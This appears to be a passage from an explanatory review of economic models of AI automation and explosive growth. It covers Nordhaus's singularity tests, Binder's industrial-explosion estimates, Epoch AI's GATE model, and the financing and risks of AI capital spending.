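Better robots can also draw capital away from workers. Suppose a courier firm finds that investing in robots earns more than buying vans for its human drivers. It stops replacing the vans, and the drivers become less productive even though their skills haven't changed. In Trammell and Korinek's example of this effect, equipment earns 40 percent of income in the part of the economy that employs people, and wages rise only if workers' own productivity grows at least two thirds as fast as robots' productivity.

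Rising wages could bring about full automation even if robots never became cheaper. In one model, robots become worth building once capital per worker exceeds the price of a robot multiplied by the ratio of capital's share of income to labour's share. If a robot that could replace one worker cost $900,000 and capital's share were 40 percent, the threshold would be $600,000 of capital per worker. A growing economy would eventually reach that threshold, provided such a robot could be built.

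If machines had every human ability, new kinds of work would not permanently restore the old pattern, because machines could do the new tasks too. People might still pay for human work for its own sake, in childcare, sport, the arts or religious services. Trammell and Korinek point out that people still spend money on horses and sailing boats, although engines have taken over most of their uses. Economic theory does not establish how much people would pay for such services in a much richer world.

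### Nordhaus's tests

Nordhaus defines an economic singularity as a point after which rapid progress in computing and AI makes economic growth rise faster and faster. He proposed six signs that an economy is approaching one:

- capital becomes an easy substitute for labour
- productivity growth speeds up
- the capital share rises
- the capital-output ratio rises, perhaps at an increasing rate
- information technology becomes a larger share of capital
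- more productivity growth escapes the official statistics

Nordhaus concluded that the singularity "is not near". According to *Failed Singularity Model*, the evidence in the early version contradicted four of the six predictions. Capital and labour were still complements, growth was not speeding up, and the share of information technology in capital was not rising sharply. The capital share had risen modestly, but probably for reasons that had little to do with a singularity. Trammell and Korinek report that extending the tests to 2025 does not change these conclusions.

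The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026) keeps three of Nordhaus's signs and adds others, such as interest rates and energy use. On 1 July 2026 it found "no decisive evidence of transformation". It rated six of its twelve indicators as neutral, four as mild evidence and two as strong evidence. The neutral indicators include growth in output, TFP and output per hour. The two strong ones are the capital share and the share of software and research in business capital.

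The strong ratings are weaker evidence of transformation than they sound. The lab compares each indicator with a range of outcomes simulated from pre-2020 data, but it holds the trend flat from 2010. A series can therefore count as strong evidence of transformation just by continuing an old upward trend, which is what the lab says both of these series are doing.

A more direct indicator of machines reproducing themselves is the share of each dollar spent on a product that goes to capital anywhere in its supply chain. This share would be 100 percent if no people were involved at any stage. For electronics, it is flat or slightly falling. The lab also dropped Nordhaus's test of a rising capital-output ratio, because automation could raise or lower the ratio. Capital might pile up early in the transition, raising the ratio, but in a fast-growing automated economy each machine would probably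 produce more, lowering it. For example, if output per unit of capital (q) rises from 0.286 to 0.5, the ratio falls from 3.5 to 2.

### Paying for automation without workers' savings

An automated economy can only grow quickly if someone finances the machines. Workers provide part of today's savings, and automation may reduce their incomes before machines earn enough to replace those savings. Edhan and Hellman (2026), in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, ask when automation could continue without workers' savings. They use the term artificial labour for AI systems and robots that do human work but that investors can own and multiply. Automation reaches "breakaway" when

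saving from capital income + saving from artificial labour's income ≥ investment needed to continue automating

The right-hand side includes replacing worn-out capital and AI systems as well as automating new tasks.

By a rough estimate from the US numbers used earlier, the economy needs to invest 24.5 percent of GDP to keep capital growing by 2 percent a year. If capital earns 40 percent of income, its owners would have to save 61 percent of their earnings to finance all of this investment themselves. That rate would fall to 41 percent if capital and artificial labour together earned 60 percent of income, and to 24.5 percent if they earned all of it. Faster capital growth would require higher saving rates.

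Breakaway can also be temporary. It lasts only if each further step of automation generates enough extra saving to cover any rise in the required investment. In Edhan and Hellman's basic version, automating another percentage point of tasks costs ten times as much when machines already do 90 percent of tasks as when they do none. Unless automation slows or machines' income grows quickly, the last tasks could become too expensive to automate without workers' savings.

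The condition can hold even if automation lowers output, because automation also shifts income to the owners of machines. Suppose output is 100, machines earn 50, and their owners save 40 percent of that, or 20. If the required investment is 21, their savings fall slightly short. Further automation cuts output to 98 but raises machines' earnings to 59, so the owners save 23.6. If the required investment has risen to 23, their savings now cover it and the condition holds. This case may be rare, since firms have little reason to automate a task when a person does it more cheaply.

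In Edhan and Hellman's model, more artificial labour always increases the savings available for automation, but it can either raise or lower workers' total income. If capital other than artificial labour earns 40 percent of income, more artificial labour raises workers' income when the elasticity of substitution between human and artificial labour is below 2.5 and lowers it when the elasticity is higher. The model takes saving rates as given, and Edhan and Hellman do not estimate how close any economy is to breakaway.

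### Production that generates its own data

Investment buys more machines, and using those machines can make them better. In *Data-Driven Automation*, Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026) model an economy in which every task produces data as a by-product. For instance, a firm that handles legal cases collects examples that could train an AI system to handle later ones. A better system makes more automation profitable, which changes what the economy produces and therefore what data it collects.

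If the capital stock is fixed, this loop is slow. Automation can spread quickly at first, but in the long run the share of tasks that people do declines only as a power of time. For example, if the share were proportional to 1 ÷ time and took ten years to fall to 10 percent, it would take another ninety to fall to 1 percent. People keep doing the remaining tasks, even if machines can do them, because the limited computing power is more useful elsewhere.

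If the economy can also accumulate capital, growth in the model instead becomes infinite within a finite time, even if each additional piece of data is worth much less than the one before and tasks are strong complements. More machines produce more output and more data, the data make machines more productive, and the extra output can be invested in more machines. No real economy could grow infinitely fast, so the result means only that nothing in the model stops the acceleration. Unlike in Nordhaus's model, this can happen even if capital and labour are not easy substitutes at the start.

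Wages eventually stagnate in this explosion. Farboodi and colleagues also find that complementarity between tasks can hurt workers in the long run, although it would protect them if technology stayed fixed. When tasks are complements, the economy has to keep producing the ones that machines do badly, and this work generates the data that allows machines to take them over. When tasks are easy to substitute for one another, capital may instead concentrate in a few tasks with plenty of data, while people keep doing others and wages keep rising. Even then, full automation follows if data from each task eventually help with every other task, directly or through a chain of related ones.

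The model assumes that data never lose their value. That seems reasonable for recordings of how to weld a joint but less so for data on customers, laws or products that keep changing. If data became outdated, firms would have to use part of their new production to relearn what they used to know, which would weaken the loop.

### Land, energy and materials

Automation removes the shortage of labour but not shortages of land and natural resources. Suppose a fixed natural resource N earns 5 percent of income and capital earns the rest. With an elasticity of 1 between them, the production function is

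Y = q × K^0.95 × N^0.05

Doubling capital now raises output by 93 percent instead of 100 percent, so diminishing returns are back, though they are weak. With an elasticity of 0.5, they are much stronger. If k is capital as a multiple of its starting level, output becomes

1 ÷ (0.95 ÷ k + 0.05)

times its starting level, which can never exceed 20. The difference is small at first and then becomes enormous:

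| Capital, as a multiple of its starting level | Output with no fixed input | Output, elasticity of 1 | Output, elasticity of 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 2 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| 10 | 10 | 8.9 | 6.9 |
| 100 | 100 | 79 | 17 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 708 | 19.6 |

Trammell and Korinek use the first of these production functions. Natural resources earn less than 5 percent of income, and that share is not noticeably rising. If the share stays constant, capital accumulation alone can no longer sustain growth forever, but it greatly multiplies the effect of technical progress. Long-run growth equals TFP growth divided by the scarce input's share of income. With a resource share of 5 percent, TFP growth of 1 percent a year would give GDP growth of 20 percent a year, compared with less than 2 percent when the scarce input is labour with a 60 percent share.

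The low share of resources today partly reflects past success at using them more efficiently, so it may not be a reliable guide to an economy a hundred times larger. Estimates of how easily other inputs can replace energy (the elasticity of substitution) are often well below 1 over short periods and higher over long ones. A very fast expansion might therefore hit resource limits that a slower one would avoid. People use less than one five-thousandth of the energy in the sunlight that reaches the Earth's surface, so energy use could grow a lot, but building the equipment to capture that energy is difficult.

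Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, argues in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) that oil is the only resource that would truly run short, once the economy had grown severalfold. Mining accounts for only about 1 percent of output, so even large increases in its costs would slow growth only slightly. His series *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates that if all mining, oil and gas extraction needed twice as much capital, the growth rate of a fully automated economy would fall by about an eighth. If extraction needed ten times as much, it would fall by 60 percent, mostly because of oil and gas.

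Replacing fossil fuels with solar power would avoid the oil shortage but limit growth in another way. Solar panels take energy to build, and an economy that runs on them cannot expand faster than they can replace that energy. The fourth part of the series estimates that current solar power takes 1.6 years to do this, counting the whole supply chain, and finds that switching from fossil fuels to solar would cut the maximum growth rate of an automated economy by more than half.

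Some materials would also become scarce. Binder sketches an advanced solar power system with very thin, short-lived panels. Generating about 100 terawatts this way (more than five times the world's current power use) would take more iodine and caesium than known reserves contain. At 1,000 terawatts, tin would also run short, and the system would use most of the copper reserves. But reserves include only what miners can profitably extract now, and designers could replace some of these materials, so the shortages suggest higher costs more than hard limits.

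### If a few tasks always need people

A small set of tasks that machines never learn would become weak links, limiting growth as a fixed resource would. Binder argues that this limit is distant, because workers who lose their other tasks can take up those that remain. If people must still do one task in twenty, moving everyone to that work would let production grow about twentyfold before it ran out of workers.

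If output doubled every year, though, a twentyfold expansion would take only a little over four years. Binder expects machines to learn the last tasks by then. They might, but those would be the tasks that had proved hardest to automate. The calculation also generously assumes that displaced workers are equally good at the remaining work.

Binder's estimates concern physical production, so they leave out doctors, lawyers and babysitters. The number of factories can grow without babysitters, but GDP could grow much more slowly than the output of steel and machines because of Baumol's cost disease.

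### How fast automated industry could double

Binder starts from government input-output tables, which record what each of about 400 US industries buys from the others. Making machinery takes steel, making steel takes ore and electricity, and all these industries need buildings and equipment. He assumes that robots and computers replace human labour and that everything else about production stays as it was in 2017. He then uses a method developed by the mathematician John von Neumann to calculate the fastest rate at which all the industries could expand together if they reinvested their whole output. This calculation applies the AK formula industry by industry, with an investment share of 100 percent.

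The calculation uses a price of $30,000 for a humanoid robot. If the robot works around the clock and replaces labour that costs $30 an hour, it pays for itself in about six weeks. Robots and computers are therefore a small part of the total cost, and most of the investment goes into factories, machines and power stations. Machinery would grow from 1 percent of output to 17 percent, and construction from 5 percent to 20 percent.

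The table shows how the doubling time changes as Binder adds more obstacles, with each row including those above it:

| Added assumption | Doubling time at current operating hours (years) | Doubling time with plants running day and night (years) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Labour is free | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| Robots and computers cost money | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| Mining costs double and other power sources replace fossil fuels | 1.4 | 1.0 |
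| New equipment takes a month to start producing, new buildings six months | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| People consume part of the output | 3.0 | 2.2 |

Today's economy could not grow at these rates immediately, because it produces too many consumer goods and too few machine tools. The second part of Binder's series models the transition, using energy output as a measure of the economy's size because all production needs energy. If half of output is invested and construction takes six months, energy output doubles in 4.3 years and doubles again in another 2.3 years. Investing more than about 70 percent of output hardly speeds up growth, because the industries that make machines cannot expand any faster.

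Forethought reaches a similar figure with two simpler methods. The first compares what factories produce in a year with the value of their capital, as in the manufacturing figures above, which naively gives a doubling time of about two years. The second estimates how long a humanoid robot would take to earn back its construction cost. A $100,000 robot working day and night at twice the average worker's pace would do so in five months, but building new factories for the robots would take longer. After adjusting for several such factors, Forethought estimates a doubling time of about a year with both methods.

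These estimates are much higher than Korinek and Suh's 18 percent a year, at which the economy doubles in about four years. Part of the gap arises because households in their model consume some of what the economy produces. If households invested everything, growth would be 40 percent a year and the economy would double in two years. Binder still gets faster growth by leaving out industries that do not help to build more machines and by assuming that plants run for longer hours.

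Growth could be faster still if automated factories stopped copying methods designed for people. The third part of Binder's series models production without offices and other capital that exists only for human workers, using the methods of the best plants and allowing cheaper machines that wear out sooner. It also considers production methods from as far back as 1947, which used more labour and less capital and would make sense again if robots made labour cheap. Binder's central estimate is a doubling time of four to eight months. The figures for short-lived machines are the most uncertain because they depend on engineering that nobody has tried at scale.

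Construction times become a bigger obstacle as growth speeds up. Suppose a factory produces its own value in new capital each year, never wears out, and takes no time to build. Capital then doubles in about eight months, and making the factory twice as productive cuts this to four. If new capital instead takes six months to build, the same improvement shortens the doubling time only from twelve months to seven.

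Forethought expects robots to become cheaper with experience. If their cost halved after every three doublings of production, as in its estimate for the economy as a whole, the growth rate would double each time. Starting from one doubling a year, the first three doublings would take three years, the next three a year and a half, and so on, so production would grow without limit within six years. Physical limits would stop this acceleration well before then. Forethought guesses that the shortest possible doubling time is days or weeks, based on how quickly fruit flies and rats multiply. Binder's advanced solar power system could reproduce itself and the factories that build it within weeks, but it relies on solar cells that are not yet in large-scale production, and more complex products such as chips could take longer.

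Chips may prevent even yearly doubling. In comments on the first part of Binder's series, one reader argues that production of the most advanced chips might not double every year with current technology, because the supply chain is complex and new equipment takes a long time to arrive. Binder replies that chips make up a small share of the capital an automated economy needs, but acknowledges that his data could hide a bottleneck within a larger industry. If nothing can replace chips, a shortage could hold up production even if chips are usually a small share of costs.

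All of these estimates also assume that machines can do every job in mining, construction and manufacturing. A forum post sharing *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), Moorhouse's podcast interview with Binder, argues that Binder's work shows such growth is possible but gives very little evidence of how likely it is. The input-output tables do make one common objection harder to defend. Anyone who accepts that machines will do all physical work, but still expects growth of 2 or 3 percent, has to explain what would stop the machines' owners from building more of them.

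## How growth feeds back into spending on AI

An automated economy's growth rate would depend on how much of its output people invested in building more machines. For today's AI, these machines are chips, data centres and their power supply. Companies decide every few months how much more to order, based on what another unit of computing is likely to earn, how much profit and credit they can draw on, and what suppliers charge for fast delivery. Growth can encourage spending through each of these factors, but some have a stronger effect than others.

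### What a unit of computing has to earn

A company profits from buying more capital until the last unit earns only its rental rate, which is the required return plus depreciation. For AI capital, *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) assumes a required return of 15 percent, because the investment is risky, and depreciation of 25 percent, because chips and servers last about four years. A $40,000 chip must therefore earn about $16,000 a year after running costs. The same amount of ordinary capital, with a required return of 5 percent and depreciation of 7 percent, needs to earn only $4,800.

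The total stock of AI capital that companies want is then

productivity × (capital share ÷ (required return + depreciation))^(1 ÷ (1 − capital share))

With a capital share of one third, the desired capital stock doubles when the AI sector's productivity doubles. It falls by 16 percent if investors demand a return of 20 percent instead of 15. Because a chip ordered today generates revenue over the next few years, the desired stock depends on the productivity companies expect rather than on current measured productivity.

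Even a profitable purchase needs financing. Companies can use their own profits, sell shares or borrow, and lenders charge more when they struggle to judge whether a project will pay. Growth helps by raising profits, but it may also raise interest rates, as the Ramsey rule implies. *Capital Efficiency, Isolation, Risk, and Ruin in Generative AI Inference Serving Infrastructure* (2026) points out that a company can improve its return on investment and still fall behind if its cost of capital rises faster.

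### A larger economy or a larger share of it

AI spending equals GDP multiplied by the share of GDP that goes to AI, so a larger economy spends more on AI even if that share stays constant. Growth can also raise the share by making AI look more profitable.

Suppose an economy about the size of that of the United States, with a GDP of $30 trillion, spends 2 percent of it on AI in the first year. The table compares ten years at that share with ten years in which the share rises steadily to 6 percent.

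| GDP growth | AI share of GDP | AI spending in year 1 | AI spending in year 10 | Ten-year total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2% | Stays at 2% | $0.6 trillion | $0.7 trillion | $6.6 trillion |
| 10% | Stays at 2% | $0.6 trillion | $1.4 trillion | $9.6 trillion |
| 2% | Rises to 6% | $0.6 trillion | $2.2 trillion | $13.4 trillion |
| 10% | Rises to 6% | $0.6 trillion | $4.2 trillion | $20.8 trillion |

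If the share of GDP spent on AI stays fixed, growth of 10 percent a year raises total AI spending over a decade by less than half compared with ordinary growth. No rich country has sustained 10 percent growth for a decade in modern times. If the share instead triples over the decade, total AI spending doubles even with ordinary growth.

If AI spending stays at a fixed share of GDP, growth adds very little to it. A dollar of AI capital that just meets its target adds about 40 cents a year to GDP. If 2 percent of GDP goes to AI, less than one cent of that 40 goes into new AI capital, while 25 cents' worth of the original dollar wears out. An AI boom can sustain itself only if growth, or the expectation of growth, leads investors to put a larger share of GDP into AI.

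Nearly all of the recent increase in AI spending comes from its rising share of GDP. By Wachter and Wachter's figures, capital spending by Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle rose from $155 billion in 2022 to a forecast $755 billion in 2026, or from 0.6 to 2.4 percent of US GDP. If the share had stayed at its 2022 level, these companies would be spending about $190 billion in 2026. Growth in nominal GDP therefore explains only about $36 billion of the $600 billion increase. The comparison is approximate because the companies also invest abroad and in things like warehouses.

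### From money to computing in the GATE model

*GATE* (2025) describes Epoch AI's Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, which simulates the full feedback loop between growth and AI spending in the world economy. In the model, a single imaginary planner divides each year's output among consumption, ordinary capital, computing hardware, and research on hardware and software. The planner looks decades ahead and chooses the path of consumption that people would value most. Epoch AI says the results depend on the user's assumptions and are not its own forecasts, and it warns that the software sometimes fails to find the best path.

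The model has three modules, and the first turns spending into effective compute. This is the number of calculations that AI hardware can perform in a year, adjusted for improvements in software. It changes by

(software progress − depreciation) × existing effective compute + new hardware × software efficiency

Better software makes existing chips more useful, while better hardware helps only when someone buys new chips. In the default settings, software efficiency initially grows by 70 percent a year and chips depreciate by 30 percent a year, so effective compute would at first grow by about 40 percent a year even if nobody bought a chip, as long as research continued. The depreciation rate comes from the Titan supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, whose 18,688 graphics processors ran for about 2.8 years on average before failing.

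Buying chips quickly is expensive in GATE, because suppliers have to build factories and find specialised equipment. If x is the hardware added in a year as a fraction of the existing stock, the default settings multiply its normal price by

((2x + 1)⁴ − 1) ÷ 8x

Economists call the extra expense an adjustment cost. For ordinary capital the multiple is only 1 + x ÷ 2.

| Capital added in one year, relative to the existing stock | Cost multiple, computing | Cost multiple, ordinary capital |
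| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 1.3 | 1.05 |
| 50% | 3.8 | 1.25 |
| 100% | 10 | 1.5 |
| 200% | 39 | 2 |

If the planner spends a sum equal to the value of all existing AI hardware, the stock grows by only 37 percent before depreciation. (For ordinary capital, the paper's parameter table says that about 70 percent of such spending would be lost, but its formula implies 27 percent.)

The 2 in the formula is a timescale in years. It is based on a sample of 635 chip factories built between 1990 and 2020, which took between 1.6 and 2.2 years from the start of construction to production, depending on the region. The exponent of 4 is less well supported. Economists often use 2 for ordinary capital, and Epoch AI chose a higher number because the chip supply chain is harder to expand.

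### From computing to tasks and output

The second module determines which tasks AI can do. The automated share of tasks rises with the logarithm of the computing used to train the largest model. Suppose AI could do every task after a millionfold increase in training compute from the point where automation starts. Each tenfold increase would then automate another sixth of the tasks. If prices stayed the same, doubling training spending would automate only another 5 percent of the tasks, so automation depends heavily on cheaper chips and better software as well as larger budgets.

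A model only has to be trained once, but each use of it takes more computing, known as inference. GATE converts inference compute into "digital workers", the number of people needed to do the same work. The hardest tasks take a billion times as much computing per digital worker as the easiest. More inference can also make up for a smaller model. By default, a hundred times as much inference improves what AI can do as much as ten times as much training, up to a limit.

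In the third module, people, digital workers and ordinary capital produce output. Labour tasks are complements, with an elasticity of substitution of about 0.6, and ordinary capital has a weight of 0.35. If AI can do unlimited amounts of a fraction f of the tasks and the stock of ordinary capital does not change, output rises by a factor of

- 1 ÷ (1 − f) if displaced workers do nothing else
- 1 ÷ (1 − f)^1.65 if they all move to the remaining tasks

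At 40 percent automation, output is 1.7 times its old level in the first case and 2.3 times in the second. The planner then decides how much of the extra output to invest in AI, and the process repeats.

### GATE's growth and investment figures

Potlogea and Ho, two of the model's developers, discuss its results in *AI and explosive growth redux* (2025). With default settings, world output can grow by more than 20 percent a year when AI has automated only 30 percent of tasks. Growth above 30 percent a year requires closer to 50 to 70 percent of tasks to be automated. In the default run, the world economy grows by 23 percent in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho consider extremely unlikely.

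A version of the model therefore adds three obstacles. The planner acts as if research spending were a tenth of its actual size, to represent companies that cannot capture the full benefit of their discoveries. The planner also assumes a 50 percent chance that AI will never automate more than 30 percent of tasks. Finally, displaced workers never move to other tasks. With all three obstacles, the modeled economy still grows 12 percent a year when AI has automated 40 percent of tasks, similar to the fastest growth in East Asia in the twentieth century.

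The formula for idle workers helps explain this number. Automating 40 percent of tasks eventually raises output by 67 percent, which is growth of 12 percent a year if the gain takes four and a half years to arrive, but only 2 percent a year if it takes twenty-five. The weak links between tasks limit the total gain in GATE as they do in other models, but heavy investment makes the gain arrive within a few years.

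In the launch announcement for *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI says computing investment may exceed 10 percent of world GDP, about fifty times its level at the time. With default settings, the model's planner immediately puts about 20 percent of world output into AI, which Epoch AI calls unrealistic. Potlogea and Ho give a higher figure of $25 trillion for 2025, about 24 percent of world output. The world saves about 27 percent of its output, so investment on that scale would take nearly all of its savings unless people consumed less.

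The planner invests this much because the potential gain is so large. Workers around the world earn about $50 trillion a year. If AI could do all their work, having it one year sooner would be worth up to $50 trillion, so spending $25 trillion to get it a year earlier could make sense. But the gain's value today depends heavily on the interest rate. A $50 trillion gain ten years away would be worth $31 trillion today at a rate of 5 percent and only $12 trillion at the 15 percent that Wachter and Wachter assume for AI investors.

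### How well the assumptions hold up

Potlogea and Ho reran the model to see why real investors spend so much less than the model's planner. Making research seem less rewarding hardly changed the planner's initial investment. Adding uncertainty about how much AI can automate cut that investment from 24 to about 15 percent of world output. That is still about $16 trillion a year, more than forty times what the five large technology companies spent in 2025.

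The reruns leave out much of what holds back a private investor. The research obstacle does not affect chip purchases, though competition could also pass most of the chips' benefit on to customers. The uncertain planner still gives full automation a 50% chance, and in the simulation full automation always turns out to be possible. Potlogea and Ho mention other explanations, such as future regulation, heavy taxes on AI profits and the cost of robots for physical tasks.

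Build times may matter even more. In GATE, building faster only costs more, so a planner with enough money can always get more chips this year. In reality, nobody could have turned $25 trillion into working chips and data centres in 2025, because the factories needed did not exist. Epoch AI acknowledges that the model's adjustment costs do not fully capture limits on electricity and chip production. If GATE imposed a fixed two-year wait for new factories, the planner would probably spend less at first, and growth would come later.

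An economist who reviewed the model for Epoch AI praised it but called its assumptions about adjustment costs controversial. The economist also questioned whether the relationship between people and AI can stay fixed for decades, since AI that helps experienced workers today might manage or replace them later. Real companies could also invest more than a planner would, because in a race where the winner takes most of the market, each company has a reason to build early even if the industry ends up with too much capacity.

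The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt objected that GATE was too slow, and that even its most aggressive preset was much slower than the outcome he considered most likely. He thought the model effectively ignored AI that works faster or better than any person, and he doubted that it allowed for AI speeding up the construction of chip factories. GATE keeps adjustment costs fixed, but they would fall as automation advanced if AI did speed up construction.

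Potlogea and Ho take some comfort from being criticized from both directions, but the objections concern different parts of the model. Greenblatt's are mainly about how fast automation could go once AI is very capable, while the economist's are about who invests and why. GATE shows that weak links alone need not prevent rapid growth if investment is large and automation is fast. Its $25 trillion estimate of the best level of investment is much less reliable. Potlogea and Ho see the gap between that estimate and actual spending as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI, but the gap is at least as likely to reflect obstacles missing from the model.

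### A share that falls before it rises

A much smaller AI share can also be optimal. *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (Ye, Tol and Wang, 2026) adds AI to DICE, a widely used model of the economy and the climate. Its planner also chooses how much to invest, but AI's benefits are more modest. Without AI, annual growth in income per person slows to 1.8 percent by 2100. If AI resembles earlier information technology, growth is about 2.1 percent in the second half of the century. If it resembles an industrial revolution, growth reaches 4.1 percent by 2100.

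In the modest version without climate damage, the best share of output to invest in AI first falls and then rises. It is about 2.1 percent in 2050 and 3.7 percent in 2100. Ye and colleagues attribute the U-shape to faster TFP growth combined with capital deepening. A plausible explanation is that people who expect to be richer want to consume more now, while automation later makes capital more valuable.

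Climate damage lowers the best share because it reduces what AI capital will earn. With little climate policy, the best share in 2100 is 3.3 percent in the modest version and 5.1 percent in the industrial-revolution version. Limiting warming to 2°C raises these shares to 3.7 and 12.7 percent. The increase is larger in the industrial-revolution version because its much faster growth causes much more warming when there is little climate policy.

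GATE's planner invests heavily from the start because full automation is within reach and spending brings it closer. Ye and colleagues' planner has no such incentive to invest early. A temporary fall in AI's share of GDP would therefore not prove that the feedback loop had failed, but it would be hard to reconcile with full automation being only a few years away.

### What AI companies' spending implies about growth

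Wachter and Wachter work backward from what the five technology companies are spending to how productive AI would have to be to justify it. Windfall Trust's *Brief #13*, a newsletter on AI economics, reports that average growth in their model rises from 2 to 7 percent. The 7 percent comes from share prices, while the spending itself implies less than 1 percentage point of extra growth a year.

The calculation from spending begins in 2022. The companies invested $155 billion that year, and if this just replaced the quarter of their capital that wore out, they owned about $620 billion of it. Wachter and Wachter expect them to invest $2,452 billion in total from 2024 to 2027. That money has to pay for a larger stock and for four years of replacement. The stock that companies want rises in proportion to productivity, so productivity must have risen by a factor of

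(2,452 ÷ 620 + 0.75) ÷ 1.75 = 2.7

The AI sector produced about 3.1 percent of GDP before the boom. Increasing its output to 2.7 times that level adds 1.7 times 3.1 percent, or a little over 5 percent of GDP. Spread over 2024 to 2030, this raises growth by about 0.8 percentage points a year. That is far above Acemoglu's estimate but well within the range of other task-based estimates.

Nearly half of the investment in this calculation is the $1,090 billion that Wachter and Wachter forecast for 2027. They based that figure on contracts and company statements, since none of the five companies had given formal guidance for the year. If spending in 2027 only matched 2026, the productivity factor would be 2.4 and the GDP gain about 4 percent.

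Wachter and Wachter also describe scenarios in which one or two more productivity booms of the same size raise GDP by 20 or 58 percent by 2030. They assume a 50 percent chance of an extra boom in 2029 and again in 2030, because those odds represent the greatest possible uncertainty. Neither the number of booms nor their probability follows from the companies' spending.

The 7 percent figure uses a standard formula for valuing shares:

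expected dividend growth = required return on shares − dividend yield

In May 2026 the dividend yield of the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, was 1.06 percent. Adding a 5 percent premium for risk to a real interest rate of 2.7 percent gives a required return of about 8 percent. Subtracting the dividend yield from that return suggests that investors expect real dividends to grow by about 7 percent a year. With a risk premium of 3 percent, the estimate would be less than 5 percent. The dividend yield leaves out share buybacks, through which many US companies return cash to investors, and counting them would lower the estimate further.

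Wachter and Wachter then assume that the AI sector grows at this rate in the long run. GDP growth approaches 7 percent only once AI makes up nearly the whole economy. In the scenario without further booms before 2031, AI raises expected GDP by 30 percent by 2050, which adds about 1 percentage point to annual growth.

Even the smaller estimate reflects what managers seem to believe, and they could be wrong. The companies may expect market shares that add up to more than the whole market. Wachter and Wachter test this by calculating the productivity gain that each company would need on its own, which ranges from a factor of 2.0 for Amazon to 6.1 for Oracle. The estimate would be too high if managers are overconfident, and too low if they are cautious or want to limit supply to protect monopoly profits.

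### How companies pay for the build-out

For years, the large technology companies paid for most of their data centres out of profits. That has become harder as their spending has doubled in a year. In its *Financial Stability Report* of December 2025, the Bank of England expected about half of the money for AI infrastructure to come from outside the companies building it, mostly as debt.

Half of the five companies' forecast spending for 2026 would be about $380 billion. According to *Capital Efficiency, Isolation, Risk, and Ruin in Generative AI Inference Serving Infrastructure*, the companies have had to take on unprecedented amounts of debt or redirect spare cash from their businesses.

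The companies differ widely in how much they depend on outside money. Wachter and Wachter expect Oracle to invest $105 billion in 2027, more than the $90 billion in revenue the company has forecast for that financial year. Oracle announced a $50 billion financing programme in February 2026. Some of its customers also pay for chips in advance or supply their own, which keeps those chips out of Oracle's investment figures.

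Other commitments do not yet appear as investment. Microsoft's signed leases that had not yet started rose from $93 billion in June 2025 to $197 billion in March 2026. Under a lease, another company pays for the building, often with borrowed money, and Microsoft promises years of rent.

In its December report, the Bank of England also noted growing links between AI companies. For example, a cloud company may invest in an AI developer that uses the money to rent the cloud company's computers. The resulting revenue looks like outside demand, although the cloud company's own money helped pay for it. If the developer failed, the cloud company would lose both its investment and a customer.

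The Bank of England warned in its July 2026 *Financial Stability Report* that AI companies' debt was becoming more complex and opaque, according to Radio Royal's *Financial stability at risk from artificial intelligence, Bank of England says*. Its Financial Policy Committee also said it was uncertain how large the productivity gains from AI would be, when they would come, and whether companies could make money from AI. US data give some reason to doubt the gains. A Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco measure of total factor productivity, adjusted for how intensively firms use their workers and equipment, grew by only 0.07 percent in the year to early 2026, according to CSIS's *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*.

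### Why spending can fall even if AI succeeds

Investment depends on how fast demand is growing as well as on its level. Suppose a company needs computing capacity in proportion to demand for its AI services, and a quarter of its capacity wears out each year. If demand grows by 60 percent a year, the company must buy new capacity equal to 85 percent of its existing stock. If growth slows to 20 percent, it needs to buy only 45 percent, so its spending relative to the stock falls by almost half even though demand is still rising quickly.

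In Wachter and Wachter's scenario without further booms, AI delivers the whole productivity gain that companies are counting on, and GDP ends up 5 percent higher. Yet AI investment falls from $1,090 billion in 2027 to $441 billion a year after 2030, because companies have built the capacity they wanted and only need to maintain it.

If AI earns less than investors expected, spending on it could fall quickly, and debt makes this more likely. Suppose a data centre costs $100 million and is expected to earn $40 million a year, of which $25 million covers depreciation. If its owner borrowed half the cost at 7 percent interest, the interest is $3.5 million a year and the profit is $11.5 million. If earnings are 30 percent lower, at $28 million, the owner loses $0.5 million. The owner then has no profit to reinvest, and lenders have good reason to charge higher interest or refuse new loans.

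The feedback between growth and AI spending would then work in reverse. Lower expected returns would reduce AI's share of GDP, and fewer orders would reduce income for chipmakers, builders and power companies. The Bank of England warned in December 2025 that a fall in asset prices could also cause losses on loans to AI companies, which would spread the damage to other borrowers.

Wachter and Wachter compare the AI build-out with the US telecommunications boom of the late 1990s, when investment peaked at about 1.5 percent of GDP, and with the railways. US railway companies eventually abandoned about 63 percent of their track, but only decades after the construction boom, when cars and motorways had taken their traffic. Chips lose their value much faster. At 25 percent depreciation a year, less than a third of it remains after four years, so if demand arrives four years late, companies will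 have to replace most of the hardware, though the buildings and power connections would still be useful.

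## Automated research and faster technical progress

A chip loses most of its value within about four years, but the idea behind a better chip does not wear out, and any number of factories can use it at once. A richer economy can pay for more research, which raises productivity and makes the economy richer still. This feedback loop is weak today because research depends on people. It would be stronger if AI could do the research, but economists disagree about how much this would speed up growth.

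### How ideas get harder to find

Economists usually describe research with this equation:

growth of ideas = ν × R^λ × A^(φ−1)

Here A is the stock of ideas (which determines TFP), R is research input (such as the number of researchers), and ν is a constant. The parameter λ is 1 if twice as many researchers make twice as many discoveries, and lower if they partly duplicate one another's work. The parameter φ describes how existing ideas affect the search for new ones. If φ is 1, a fixed number of researchers can keep ideas growing at a constant rate. Semi-endogenous growth theories assume that φ is below 1, in which case growth slows unless research input keeps rising.

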